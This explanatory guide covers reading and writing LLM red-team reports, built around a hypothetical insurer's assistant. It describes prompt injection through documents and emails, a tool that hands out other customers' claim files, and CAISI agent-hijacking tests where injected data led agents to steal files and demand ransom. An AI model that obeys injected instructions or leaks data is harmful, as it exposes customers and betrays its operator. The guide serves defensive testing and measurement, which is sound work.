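# Using a red-team report to find weak guardrails in an LLM application and decide when stronger defences are needed

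## What a red-team report covers and which guardrails it tests

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the practice began in military war games and spread to computer security. Companies now also use it to test software built on a large language model (LLM), a type of AI that takes in text and writes text in reply. A red-team report records what the testers tried, what happened and which weaknesses they found. Its readers usually need to decide whether an application can go live or stay live, and what the engineers should repair first.

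A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an LLM application from producing a forbidden output or action. Most applications have several, at different points, so knowing only that an assistant leaked data does little to help someone choose which guardrail to change.

### One request through an insurer's assistant

A hypothetical insurer has a support assistant on its website that answers policy questions, reads claim files and can issue refunds. It handles 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of them attacks. The insurer's testers drew up 200 attack goals. An attack goal is the forbidden result a tester tries to obtain, however the attack is worded. Every goal was to obtain another customer's data. The testers tried each goal once, and an automated judge, a program that decides whether an attack succeeded, counted 24 successes. Nobody tried to extract a refund, so the test produced no evidence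 about refunds.

Now suppose an honest customer logs in and asks why the insurer paid only part of her claim for a burst pipe, and whether she can have the rest. The application puts a system prompt before her message. This contains the insurer's standing instructions, such as to discuss only insurance and never to reveal one customer's details to another. The application then searches the insurer's records and adds the policy wording and her claim file, which has a plumber's report attached. The model receives all of this as one long text. It may respond with a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as look up a payment or refund £140. The application carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its answer.

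The plumber is an outsider, but his report appears in the same text as the insurer's instructions. The application sends the refund before it writes its answer, so a check on the answer can't stop the refund.

### Where the guardrails sit

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its guardrail software, sorts guardrails by when they run: on the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and the output. The insurer also relies on its staff, its written instructions and the model's own training.

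| Guardrail | Position | What it has to work with | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Inside the model | The whole text: instructions, messages, documents, tool results | A reliable mark of who wrote which part |
| Written instructions | System prompt | Whatever the model reads | Any means of enforcement |
| Fixed dialogue flows | Around the model | A label for the kind of request | Details that the label leaves out |
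| Input filter | Before the model | The customer's message | Documents fetched later; the model's response |
| Retrieval filter | Between search and model | The passages found | What the model will do with them |
| Output filter | After the model | The draft answer | Power over actions already taken |
| Permissions | Between the tool call and the insurer's records | The logged-in identity, the record, the action | The conversation and the reason for the request |
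| Human approval | Before an action takes effect | What the approval screen shows | Whatever the screen omits |

The model's developer trains it to refuse requests that are harmful in general, such as those for hate speech or help with weapons. A request for a claim file looks like neither. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, points out that the same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, at very different risk. The insurer's written instructions are supposed to cover the risks specific to its product, but *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) observes that LLMs cannot dependably tell the operator's part of the text from the user's. A user's message may therefore override an instruction never to reveal a stranger's claim.

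NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* describes fixed dialogue flows, which can send a predefined response instead of one generated by the model. If every request to change bank details gets the same reply with a telephone number, clever wording can't change that reply. This works only for requests that someone anticipated and that the software labels correctly.

Input and output filters do different jobs. Rawat and colleagues distinguish the intent to attack from the success of an attack. In their account, an input filter is meant to stop every attempt, including the many that the model would have refused anyway, so it restricts users more than a check that looks only for successful attacks. That extra restriction matters to an insurer with 99,900 innocent conversations a day. An output filter can check the draft for an actual claim number, but it cannot tell a customer's claim number from her neighbour's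 unless the application also supplies her identity.

Permissions are a different kind of guardrail because they don't depend on interpreting text. If the lookup tool returns only files belonging to the logged-in customer, an attacker who fools the model still can't get anyone else's file. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input may output anything, including private information in that input. On that assumption, the safest place to stop a leak is before the file reaches the model. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has moved in the same direction. A founder of its LLM project recommends enforceable controls on what these systems can access and do, on the assumption that someone will sometimes fool them. Permissions can't stop a customer who is allowed to request refunds from talking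 the assistant into one she isn't entitled to. A human approver can help there if the screen shows her claim as well as the amount.

### The attacks

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text the model reads, such as a document or web page, and the model follows them against its operator's or user's wishes. In a data leak, the application reveals information to someone with no right to it. Tool misuse is getting the application to take an action, such as a refund or a deletion, that its operator never meant to allow.

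Jailbreaks and injections are methods of attack, while leaks and misused tools are the harm that results, so one incident often fits two of these categories. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden instructions, which make the assistant include a malicious link in its summary. The plumber's report could carry instructions into the insurer's assistant in the same way, and the customer who triggered the attack would have done nothing wrong.

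The meaning of "prompt injection" varies, which makes reports harder to compare. OWASP's definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, also includes what users type themselves, and Rawat and colleagues split the term into direct and indirect injection. Anyone comparing two injection counts should check which meaning each team used.

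OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of LLM risks, though it would have missed the top ten if ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but it is hard to test because successful defences leave no incidents to count.

### What sets red teaming apart from a benchmark or a penetration test

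A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can put to any model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models easy to compare. However, a benchmark covers only harms that somebody has already defined, and no public benchmark contains questions about this insurer's claim files. Red teaming takes more human work but can reveal failures nobody had listed. Automation has made the two methods less distinct. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes the attacks, the target application responds, and a judge model marks the responses. If a team runs the same attacks every month, the exercise starts to closely resemble a benchmark.

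A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, and repeating the steps that exposed a flaw will usually expose it again. An LLM normally chooses its words with an element of chance, so the same message may draw a refusal the first time and a stranger's claim number the next. A single try therefore reveals little about how often a failure will occur, so results are expressed as rates. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) concludes that outcomes are not simply pass or fail, and that attention has to shift from one-time breaches to statistical thresholds.

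LLM applications can still have ordinary security flaws that are unrelated to the model. In one AI video service, for example, Microsoft's testers found an outdated component through which an attacker could have reached internal resources. OWASP's guide therefore covers testing of the model, the guardrails and prompts around it, the wider system (including its storage and connections), and how the whole application behaves in use.

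So the red team tests the application. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, documentation from the maker of a testing tool, lists weaknesses that appear only after someone connects a model to data and tools, including leaks from retrieved documents and unauthorised data access. The insurer can't learn from the model developer's own red-team results, however good, whether its lookup tool hands out the wrong file. Failures of the bare model don't always carry over to the application either, since the insurer's output filter may block a jailbreak that works on the model alone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes widening the scope further, to the people and governance around the system.

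### Proof that a failure exists, and measurement

A report can prove that a failure exists. One conversation in which the assistant reveals another customer's claim is enough, provided a person has checked that the data were real and belonged to someone else. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use an "existence proof" and value it for revealing problems nobody thought to look for. It doesn't show how often the failure happens. Nor does finding no failures prove that none exist, because the team may have looked in the wrong places.

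The other use is measurement. Here the insurer uses 24 successes out of 200 goals to make a much bigger claim, about attacks that nobody has yet made. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial. The survival rate among enrolled patients is a fact about those patients, but concluding that the treatment will help others is an inference that depends on who enrolled and what the doctors counted. The insurer's inference depends on how the testers picked their 200 goals, how many attempts they allowed for each, and how often the judge was wrong.

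If the lookup tool has returned a stranger's file even once, the insurer's engineers have enough reason to repair it without knowing the exact rate. But whoever decides to leave a weakness in place needs some idea of how often it will cause harm.

For its first years in AI, red teaming was mostly a search for examples. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which also quotes the 2023 US executive order's definition of the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". That definition doesn't mention counting them. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still described red teaming as a qualitative approach that could lead to automated, quantitative evaluation. Automation then made it easier to run many attempts,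 and people began to count. Promptfoo now presents a quantitative measure of risk as what distinguishes red teaming from other security work. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that practice has moved towards numbers, but argue that the comparisons people draw from those numbers often lack support.

OWASP's guidance developed in the same way. Its January 2025 guide was a high-level primer, though it already included the warning about statistical thresholds. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, sets out eight phases from planning to remediation and asks for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, lists attack success rate and false-positive rate among the measures in the draft released for public comment.

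### Five possible decisions

The insurer can accept the risk by leaving the application as it is and recording the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place. That would be reasonable if testers had only got the assistant to write a rude poem, but it is hard to defend when other people's claim files are at risk.

A team can adjust an existing guardrail by rewording an instruction or making a filter more sensitive. This takes little time or money, but a more sensitive filter will usually stop more legitimate requests or answers by mistake (false blocks).

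Developers can add a stronger defence, meaning a different kind of measure from the one that failed. For example, if a written instruction failed to keep customers' files separate, a lookup tool that can only open the logged-in customer's files might work, and honest customers would lose nothing.

Restricting the application makes it less useful. The insurer might hand refunds back to its staff, or let the assistant explain policies but not open claim files.

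The insurer can instead keep the application off the website, or take it down, until a new test gives better results. This may be its only choice if it can't work out how the 24 attacks got through and an assistant without claim files would be of no use to its customers.

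## Planning the test and writing up the findings

The insurer will use the report to choose among those five decisions, and its usefulness depends largely on what the testers wrote down before the first attack. Suppose a director sees that attacks succeeded on 24 of 200 goals and asks whether 12% is acceptable. The testers can only offer an opinion unless someone settled beforehand what rate would be too high, what counts as a success and whose attacks the goals represent.

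### What to settle before testing

Testers start with the attackers they are worried about, because different attackers have different access. A dishonest customer can log in and type anything, and someone with a stolen password can do the same from another person's account. The plumber can't use the chat, but he can write a report that the assistant will read. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its AI Exchange guide, recommends assuming that attackers already know the attacks in the test set. Any attack that works is therefore likely to happen wherever outsiders can type to the model directly. With a doctored document, the likelihood depends on whether the attacker can get it into the records unnoticed.

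The next step is to write criteria for a successful attack that are precise enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually agree on the result. "The assistant leaks data" is too vague. It doesn't settle whether an attack succeeds if the assistant confirms that a neighbour holds a policy but gives no details, makes up a plausible claim number that belongs to nobody, or fetches a stranger's file and then refuses to discuss it. OWASP treats a case similar to the last one as a failure. If a search tool returns passages the user has no right to see, it fails the test even if the model declines to use them, because the data have already been exposed. The insurer could count an attack as successful only when the reply contains a true fact from another customer's file, and record unauthorised fetches separately.

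The team should also set the number of attempts per attack in advance. If an attack has a 5% chance of working each time, a tester who tries it ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the tries are independent). The team should set a maximum conversation length too. According to OWASP, a system's resistance to single messages doesn't predict its resistance over many turns, so testers should run single-message and multi-turn tests separately. Some attempts will end in a time-out or an empty reply, and the team should decide beforehand whether to repeat them or leave them out of the total.

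The configuration under test should match the one customers use, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions. OWASP advises sending attacks through the application's normal interface, so that they pass through its filters, rather than directly to the model. If the insurer wants to know whether a new input filter helps, it needs a second configuration that differs only in that filter, and it must test both with the same goals and number of attempts. Before attacking anything, testers should also check that each guardrail works under normal conditions. If the lookup tool grants even a plain request for someone else's file, the permission check isn't working, and an attack that obtains the file doesn't show that the check can be bypassed.

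Testers need legitimate requests as well as attacks, because an assistant that refused everybody would have an attack success rate of 0%. Some of these requests should look like attacks, such as a wife asking about a joint policy, a broker acting for a client, or a customer whose burst pipe also flooded the flat below. OWASP suggests running them through the same test software as the attacks, which makes it easy to count wrongly blocked requests alongside leaks.

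Finally, the testers and managers agree on thresholds, what will happen if the application crosses one, and who must act. The insurer might decide to repair the application before launch if even one leak of a claim file is confirmed, and to adjust a filter if it blocks more than 1 in 100 legitimate requests. The right thresholds depend on how much harm a leak would do and how many attacks the insurer expects. OWASP also recommends removing attacks whose success the company would accept, such as the rude poem, but keeping them on file in case its tolerance changes.

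### Why a late threshold proves little

A threshold is only informative if the application could have failed to meet it. Suppose the insurer had set a limit of 5% before the test, or 10 successful attacks out of 200. The 24 successful attacks would then have been a clear failure. If the managers choose a limit after seeing the 12% result, those who want to launch can propose 15%, which the assistant passes, and those who want to wait can propose 10%, which it fails. Both limits sound reasonable, but neither verdict adds information to the result, because each side knew the verdict when it picked the limit.

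Less obvious choices can have the same effect. Suppose someone decides after seeing the results that 40 of the 200 goals were unrealistic. If those 40 include 16 of the 24 successes, removing them leaves 8 successes in 160 goals, a rate of 5%, and the assistant now meets the 5% limit without any change to its software. The 40 goals may really have been unrealistic, but when the person making a correction already knows the score, it's hard for anyone else to tell whether the correction is honest. It is better to review the goals before the test or, failing that, to publish both rates.

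Testers will sometimes find a failure that no threshold covers, and they should still report it. If the results suggest that a threshold was badly chosen, the insurer can change it, but the new threshold should apply only from the next test, on attacks that nobody has run yet. A dated copy of the plan, stored where the testers can't edit it, is enough to prove whether a threshold was set before the results came in.

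### The probabilistic threat model

In computer security, a threat model is a description of who might attack a system and how. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a version with probabilities, which turns several of the choices above into mathematics. It has three parts, written M = (s, D, C):

- s is the success criteria, a function that takes a goal and a response and returns 1 if the response really is the forbidden result and 0 if it isn't.
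- D is the distribution of goals, meaning how likely each goal is to come up.
- C is the conditions: the attackers' resources and information, and the constraints on them.

With one attempt per goal, the quantity the insurer wants to know is

α = P(s(response, goal) = 1), for a goal drawn at random from D under conditions C.

The 12% is only an estimate of α, because the automated judge approximates s, the verdict of an expert who always applies the company's policy correctly, and the 200 goals are a sample used to represent D.

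Precise criteria can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone would agree on the score, but it would have nothing to do with safety. They also found real cases of test prompts that didn't match the rule under test. An earlier comparison of jailbreaks had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category, they judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the reported successes may therefore be answers to acceptable questions.

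The distribution of goals is the hardest part for the insurer to get right. Suppose that 50 of its 200 goals involved a doctored document and produced 18 of the successes (36%), while the other 150 involved only typed messages and produced 6 (4%). The overall rate of 12% is correct only if real attackers use documents a quarter of the time, as the testers did. If they used documents half the time, the rate would be 20%, and if they used them one time in ten, it would be about 7%.

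The insurer could copy the mix from its 100 attacks a day, but it knows only about the attacks it noticed, and attackers may switch methods once they find one that works. Every choice of D is open to this objection. The testers can explain where their mix came from and give the successes and attempts for each kind of goal, so that a reader who expects a different mix can redo the calculation.

### OWASP's manual and its AI Exchange

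Planning is the first of the eight phases in the manual that OWASP published in October 2026. NeuralTrust summarised all eight when the draft came out in July. In the second phase, reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target, for instance by inferring its model family from how it refuses unsafe requests. They then map every point where someone could reach or influence the system, mark the guardrails, and match known threats to each point. The attacks come in the fourth phase, so the insurer can revise its goals and thresholds while it maps the system, as long as it freezes them before the attacks begin.

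The fifth phase tests whether an attack can persist, for example by corrupting an assistant's memory so that the damage outlasts one conversation, and whether an attacker can make the system take actions it shouldn't. In the sixth phase, testers work out what data the attacks exposed and how far the harm could spread.

NeuralTrust's account of the last two phases, reporting and remediation, is the most useful part for someone writing a report. The scores include the attack success rate, the false alarm rate, recall (the share of real attacks that a detector catches) and pass@k (whether at least one of k attempts succeeds). The scoring has to be reproducible so that results stay meaningful after a model update, and the report has to make sense to executives, engineers and compliance staff. In the remediation phase, the team pairs every confirmed attack with a way of detecting it and adds successful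 attacks to the automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the software. For a leak through the lookup tool, the insurer could set an alarm for any file whose owner isn't the logged-in customer, and run the same attack on every new release.

The OWASP AI Exchange has a similar eight-step procedure, which runs from defining objectives to retesting after the repairs. Many reports would benefit from its rule that testers set minimum coverage at the start, specifying which parts of the system they will test, how thoroughly and with how many attacks, and then report every untested category of threat as a finding.

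The insurer's test included no attempt to extract a refund, but a manager who reads about 24 leaks and no bad refunds could easily conclude that refunds are safe. A separate finding titled "Refund tool not tested", with an owner and a date, makes that mistake much less likely and gives the insurer a reason to have staff approve refunds in the meantime. No report can list everything that was not tested, but limiting such findings to the threats and components the team identified while mapping the system should keep the list short enough to read.

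### What the testing tools record

A team could try 200 goals by hand, but trying each one ten times on three configurations takes 6,000 conversations, so testers normally use software for at least part of the work. They also need a thorough log. Record keeping is a separate step in the red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI). Chouldechova and colleagues explain that faults in a success rate are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed data. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't enough. For each attempt, the insurer should keep the whole conversation, the documents and tool calls, the settings, every guardrail's response and the judge's verdict.

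garak is an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that sends a model large numbers of known attacks. According to garak's *Reporting*, part of its documentation, each run produces a full log, a second log containing only the successful attacks, and a web page of scores. When there are at least 30 results, garak adds a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the sample. Unless somebody has measured how often its detector (garak's term for a judge) makes mistakes, the calculation treats the detector as perfect.

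garak also grades the target from 1 to 5, partly by comparing it with other models and systems that its developers have recently tested. The insurer can't learn much from a good relative grade about whether strangers can read its claim files.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, stores messages, responses and scores in a database. It is more a set of components than a finished scanner, so testers choose the goals, assemble the attacks, interpret the scores and write the report themselves.

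Promptfoo generates attacks for a particular application and produces a report with risk figures and suggested remedies. According to the company's instructions, people still need to review the flagged responses, decide which weaknesses matter most, choose the repairs and rerun the tests.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, and promised to keep developing the open-source version. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used the tools, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). A company that builds on OpenAI's models may now be testing them with software from the same supplier. This is a good reason to keep the raw logs and have someone else check a sample of the verdicts, although it doesn't make the results wrong and anyone can inspect the open-source code.

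DefectDojo, a system for tracking security flaws, can import garak's log of successes and turn it into findings automatically. According to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, it merges all successes with the same attack type, target and detector into one finding and counts them. This saves a lot of sorting, but the file contains only successes, so a tester has to look up the number of attempts elsewhere. DefectDojo also works out severity from the detector's score and the type of attack, so the rating doesn't take into account whose data leaked.

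### One complete finding

A finding should give an engineer who wasn't at the test enough detail to reproduce the failure, fix it and know when the fix is due. Here is one the insurer's testers might write.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Assistant gives a customer details from another customer's claim file |
| Component | Claim lookup tool, at the point where it opens files in the claims database |
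| Conditions | Live configuration, release 4.2, 16 November 2026. The tester used an ordinary customer account, had no inside knowledge and posed as a relative of the claimant. Maximum ten messages per attempt |
| Successes over attempts | 7 of 10 when testers repeated this attack. The original success is one of the 24 that the automated judge counted across 200 goals |
| Evidence | "We paid [name] of [address] [amount] on [date]." A claims handler confirmed that the details were genuine and belonged to someone else. Full log: restricted folder, entry 117 |
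| Cause | The tool opens any file whose number it receives, without checking who owns it. In the three failed repeats, the model never called the tool |
| Harm | Anyone with an account and another customer's claim number could learn that customer's name, address and payments |
| Remedy | Make the tool refuse files that the logged-in customer has no right to see. Switch off claim lookup until then |
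| Owner | Head of claims systems |
| Retest | 14 December 2026, with the same attack, new variations on it and the set of legitimate requests |

OWASP asks for the observed reproduction rate because an LLM may behave differently each time. Here, the three failed attempts also help identify the cause. In those attempts the model refused to look up the file, but the tool returned a file every time the model requested one. A stricter system prompt might reduce the seven successes to two, but it would leave the fault in the tool. An engineer can confirm the fault by sending a request to the tool without going through the model, which OWASP recommends as a separate test.

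The cause applies only to this attack. The testers shouldn't assume it explains the other 23 counted successes, which may have different causes or may not be leaks at all. The retest should include the legitimate requests because the obvious repair could easily lock the wife out of her joint policy. Most reports also include a severity rating so that the owner knows which finding to deal with first.

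By contrast, a finding that reads only "Jailbreak possible, 12%" identifies a kind of attack but no harm. A reader can't tell whether the 12% refers to goals, attempts or customers, or which part of the application failed. An engineer would probably reword the system prompt, since that is the quickest thing to change, and the lookup tool would keep opening other people's files. Nobody could repeat the test from this finding to check whether the new wording helped.

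### Redaction

The evidence in the finding omits the customer's personal details, which would make the report another leak, and the wording of the attack, which anyone who got hold of a copy could use as instructions. The redacted version is enough for directors, but the engineers who repair the tool need both, so the entry includes a reference to the full log.

However, redaction can also remove evidence that would have changed a reader's mind, so readers need to know who could remove material and whether they did. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes this information with its reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models, working only from the internal version. They disclosed that Anthropic had the right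 to redact or veto their review but had removed nothing. They also said that Anthropic's feedback had led them to make minor changes but not to alter any conclusion.

For a later assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It did so and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures don't let readers check the reasoning, but they show how much of it readers have to take on trust.

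The insurer can easily follow the same practice. Wherever the testers remove something, they can note what kind of material it was and whether the conclusion depends on it. If it does, a decision-maker, or an independent person they trust, should read the full version.

### When to tell the model's supplier

The insurer rents its model from a developer, who needs to know about any failure that also occurs on the bare model, without the insurer's instructions or tools. If a new kind of jailbreak works on the bare model, every other company that uses the model is probably exposed, and only the developer can retrain it. The developer doesn't need to hear about faults in the insurer's lookup tool, which it can't repair. If the insurer bought a filter or other component from someone else, that supplier needs to know about faults in it. A known attack that works no better than usual is hardly worth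 reporting, unless the supplier had said that its model would resist it.

A report to the supplier should include the model version, the settings, the success rate on the bare model and the exact wording of the attack, which the supplier needs to reproduce it. Because it contains a working attack, the report should go through a private channel, and all customer data should be removed first. Retraining may take months, and the insurer can't control when it happens or whether it works, so the insurer should add its own defence in the meantime.

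Testers can also warn people other than the supplier. garak's *Reporting hits* recommends the AI Vulnerability Database, which collects reports of such weaknesses, and garak includes a program that prepares the report automatically. If an attack still works on other companies' applications, it makes sense to tell the supplier first and allow time for a repair before reporting it to a public database.

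## Reading attack success rates

The insurer's testers reached 24 of their 200 goals, or 12%. If they had drawn up another 200 goals in the same way, they would probably have reached a different number, perhaps 19 or 30. Anyone who compares the 12% with a threshold needs to know how much the rate could vary by chance and how it changes when attackers try more than once.

### How far luck could have moved the 12%

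A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula that Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of goals and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.12 and n = 200, the interval is (0.1296 ± 0.0461) / 1.0192, or 8.2% to 17.2%.

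Many people use a simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which works badly when successes are rare. For 1 success in 200, it gives a lower limit of −0.5%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula gives 0.1% to 2.8%.

The insurer's interval lies entirely above 5%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for missing a 5% limit. But limits of 10% and 15% both fall inside the interval, and 200 goals can't settle whether the true rate is above or below either of them. NIST works through a similar case from manufacturing, in which 13% of 200 items are defective and the requirement is no more than 10%. The lower limit is 9.6%, so the sample doesn't prove that the factory broke the requirement. (That calculation uses z = 1.645, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

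An application can also look safer than it is by chance. If the testers had reached exactly 10 goals, the application would have met the 5% limit, but its true rate could have been anywhere from 2.7% to 9.0%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, the insurer would need no more than 4 successes in 200. When the team sets the threshold, it should therefore decide whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper end of the interval.

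Testing more goals narrows the interval, but it takes about four times as many goals to halve the width. With 96 successes in 800 goals, the rate is still 12% and the interval is 9.9% to 14.4%.

The formula assumes that the goals are independent. If the testers had really thought of 50 goals and worded each in four ways, and all four wordings always succeeded or failed together, they would have 6 successes in 50 and an interval of 5.6% to 23.8%. The interval also leaves out the judge's mistakes and any mismatch between the testers' goals and those of real attackers, and either could easily matter more than luck.

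### When no attack succeeds

Suppose instead that all 200 attacks had failed. The observed success rate would be 0%, but a true rate of 1% would still produce 200 failures in a row 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The usual upper limit on the true rate is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 1.5%.

When n is more than about 30, the answer is always close to 3/n, hence the name "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero, or who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation. (Wilson's formula gives 1.9% for 0 in 200, mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.)

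The same arithmetic applies to published results. Attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 model failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result, but by the rule of three, the true attack success rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

The rule of three's limit applies only to the kind of attack that was tested. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test by the security company Quarkslab in which the first 129 attempts on a support assistant failed before a different kind of attack succeeded. After those 129 failures, the rule of three would again have given an upper limit of 2.3%. That may have been a fair limit for the kind of attack the testers had been using, but not for the kind they hadn't yet tried.

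If the insurer ran 3,000 attacks and none succeeded, it could lower its limit for data theft to 0.1%. But if all 3,000 were variations on typed messages, the plumber's report would still be untested.

### Ten attempts instead of one

The testers tried each goal once, while a real attacker can open a new conversation and try again. The earlier calculation, for ten attempts with a 5% chance each, is one case of a general formula. With K independent attempts, each with a chance p, the chance of at least one success is

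1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 12% and K = 10, this is 72%. It is tempting to conclude that ten attempts would reach 72% of the insurer's goals, but that is true only if every goal has the same 12% chance. Perhaps 24 goals always succeed and the other 176 never do. One attempt per goal would give 12% in that case too, and so would ten. Many other mixtures fit the same result:

| Chance of success per attempt | Goals reached in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
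|---|---|---|---|
| 12% for every goal | 12% | 72% | Almost 100% |
| 75% for 20 goals, 5% for 180 | 12% | 46% | 99% |
| 60% for 40 goals, none for 160 | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% for 24 goals, none for 176 | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If the true average success rate is 12% per attempt, ten attempts at each goal will achieve between 12% and 72% of the goals, and the average alone can't narrow that range. The worst case, 72%, occurs when every goal has the same chance of being achieved on each attempt. When the chances differ, many of the extra attempts are wasted on goals that the attacker has already achieved or never will.

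The engineers' work also depends on which row is closest to the truth. If the bottom row is closest, they have 24 weak points to find and repair. If the top row is, the assistant was no more vulnerable to the 24 goals that succeeded than to the others, so blocking only those 24 would leave it nearly as exposed as before.

An easy way to tell these two cases apart is to run all 200 goals a second time. If every goal has a 12% chance, the testers should again get about 24 successes, but only about three will be on goals that succeeded the first time. If 24 goals always succeed, the same 24 will succeed again.

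Trying each goal ten times would reveal more, though the rate for any one goal would still be rough. The leak through the lookup tool succeeded in 7 of 10 repeats, so its true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. A goal that is never reached in ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%. The pattern across 200 goals would still be clear enough to rule out most of the table. A red-team report therefore needs to give the number of successes and attempts for each goal as well as the average.

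Repeats don't replace new goals, however. If the testers tried each of the 200 goals ten times and the same 24 succeeded every time, they would have 240 successes in 2,000 attempts, and Wilson's formula would give an interval of 10.6% to 13.5%. That interval would be too narrow for estimating how the assistant would do on untested goals. The correct n for that estimate is still 200, because the 2,000 attempts cover only 200 goals.

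The names of rates for repeated attempts are also confusing. Most rates "at k", such as pass@k, count a goal if at least one of k attempts works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if all k attempts work, to find reliable attacks. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the rate at ten attempts would be 72% under the usual rule and practically zero under the other. The insurer should use the usual rule, because one successful attempt is enough to show a stranger a claim file.

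### How real systems respond to repeated attempts

In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, repeated attempts raised the attack success rate, but by less than the formula predicts from the average. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In each test, an agent worked on an ordinary task in a simulated setting, such as an office or a bank, and came across data containing a prompt injection. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The model was an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are now out of date.

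Across five of the attacker's tasks, the average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. Some attacks must therefore have been much harder than others, and CAISI did find large differences between tasks. The tasks also varied in potential harm. One only sent an innocuous email to an outsider, while another stole the user's files, deleted them and demanded a ransom. The theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason.

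For a later model, attack success rates were fairly close to the formula at ten attempts but well below it at 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. A team that stopped at ten might well have concluded that all the attacks were about equally likely to work.

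Long runs are expensive, since 1,000 attempts at each of 200 goals would take 200,000 conversations. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the result from a smaller test. They assume that the chances of success for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They fit these to the number of successes on each goal. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of goals not yet reached shrinks in proportion to N^−α, so a team that has already made n attempts per goal can estimate:

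rate at N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n attempts) × (n/N)^α

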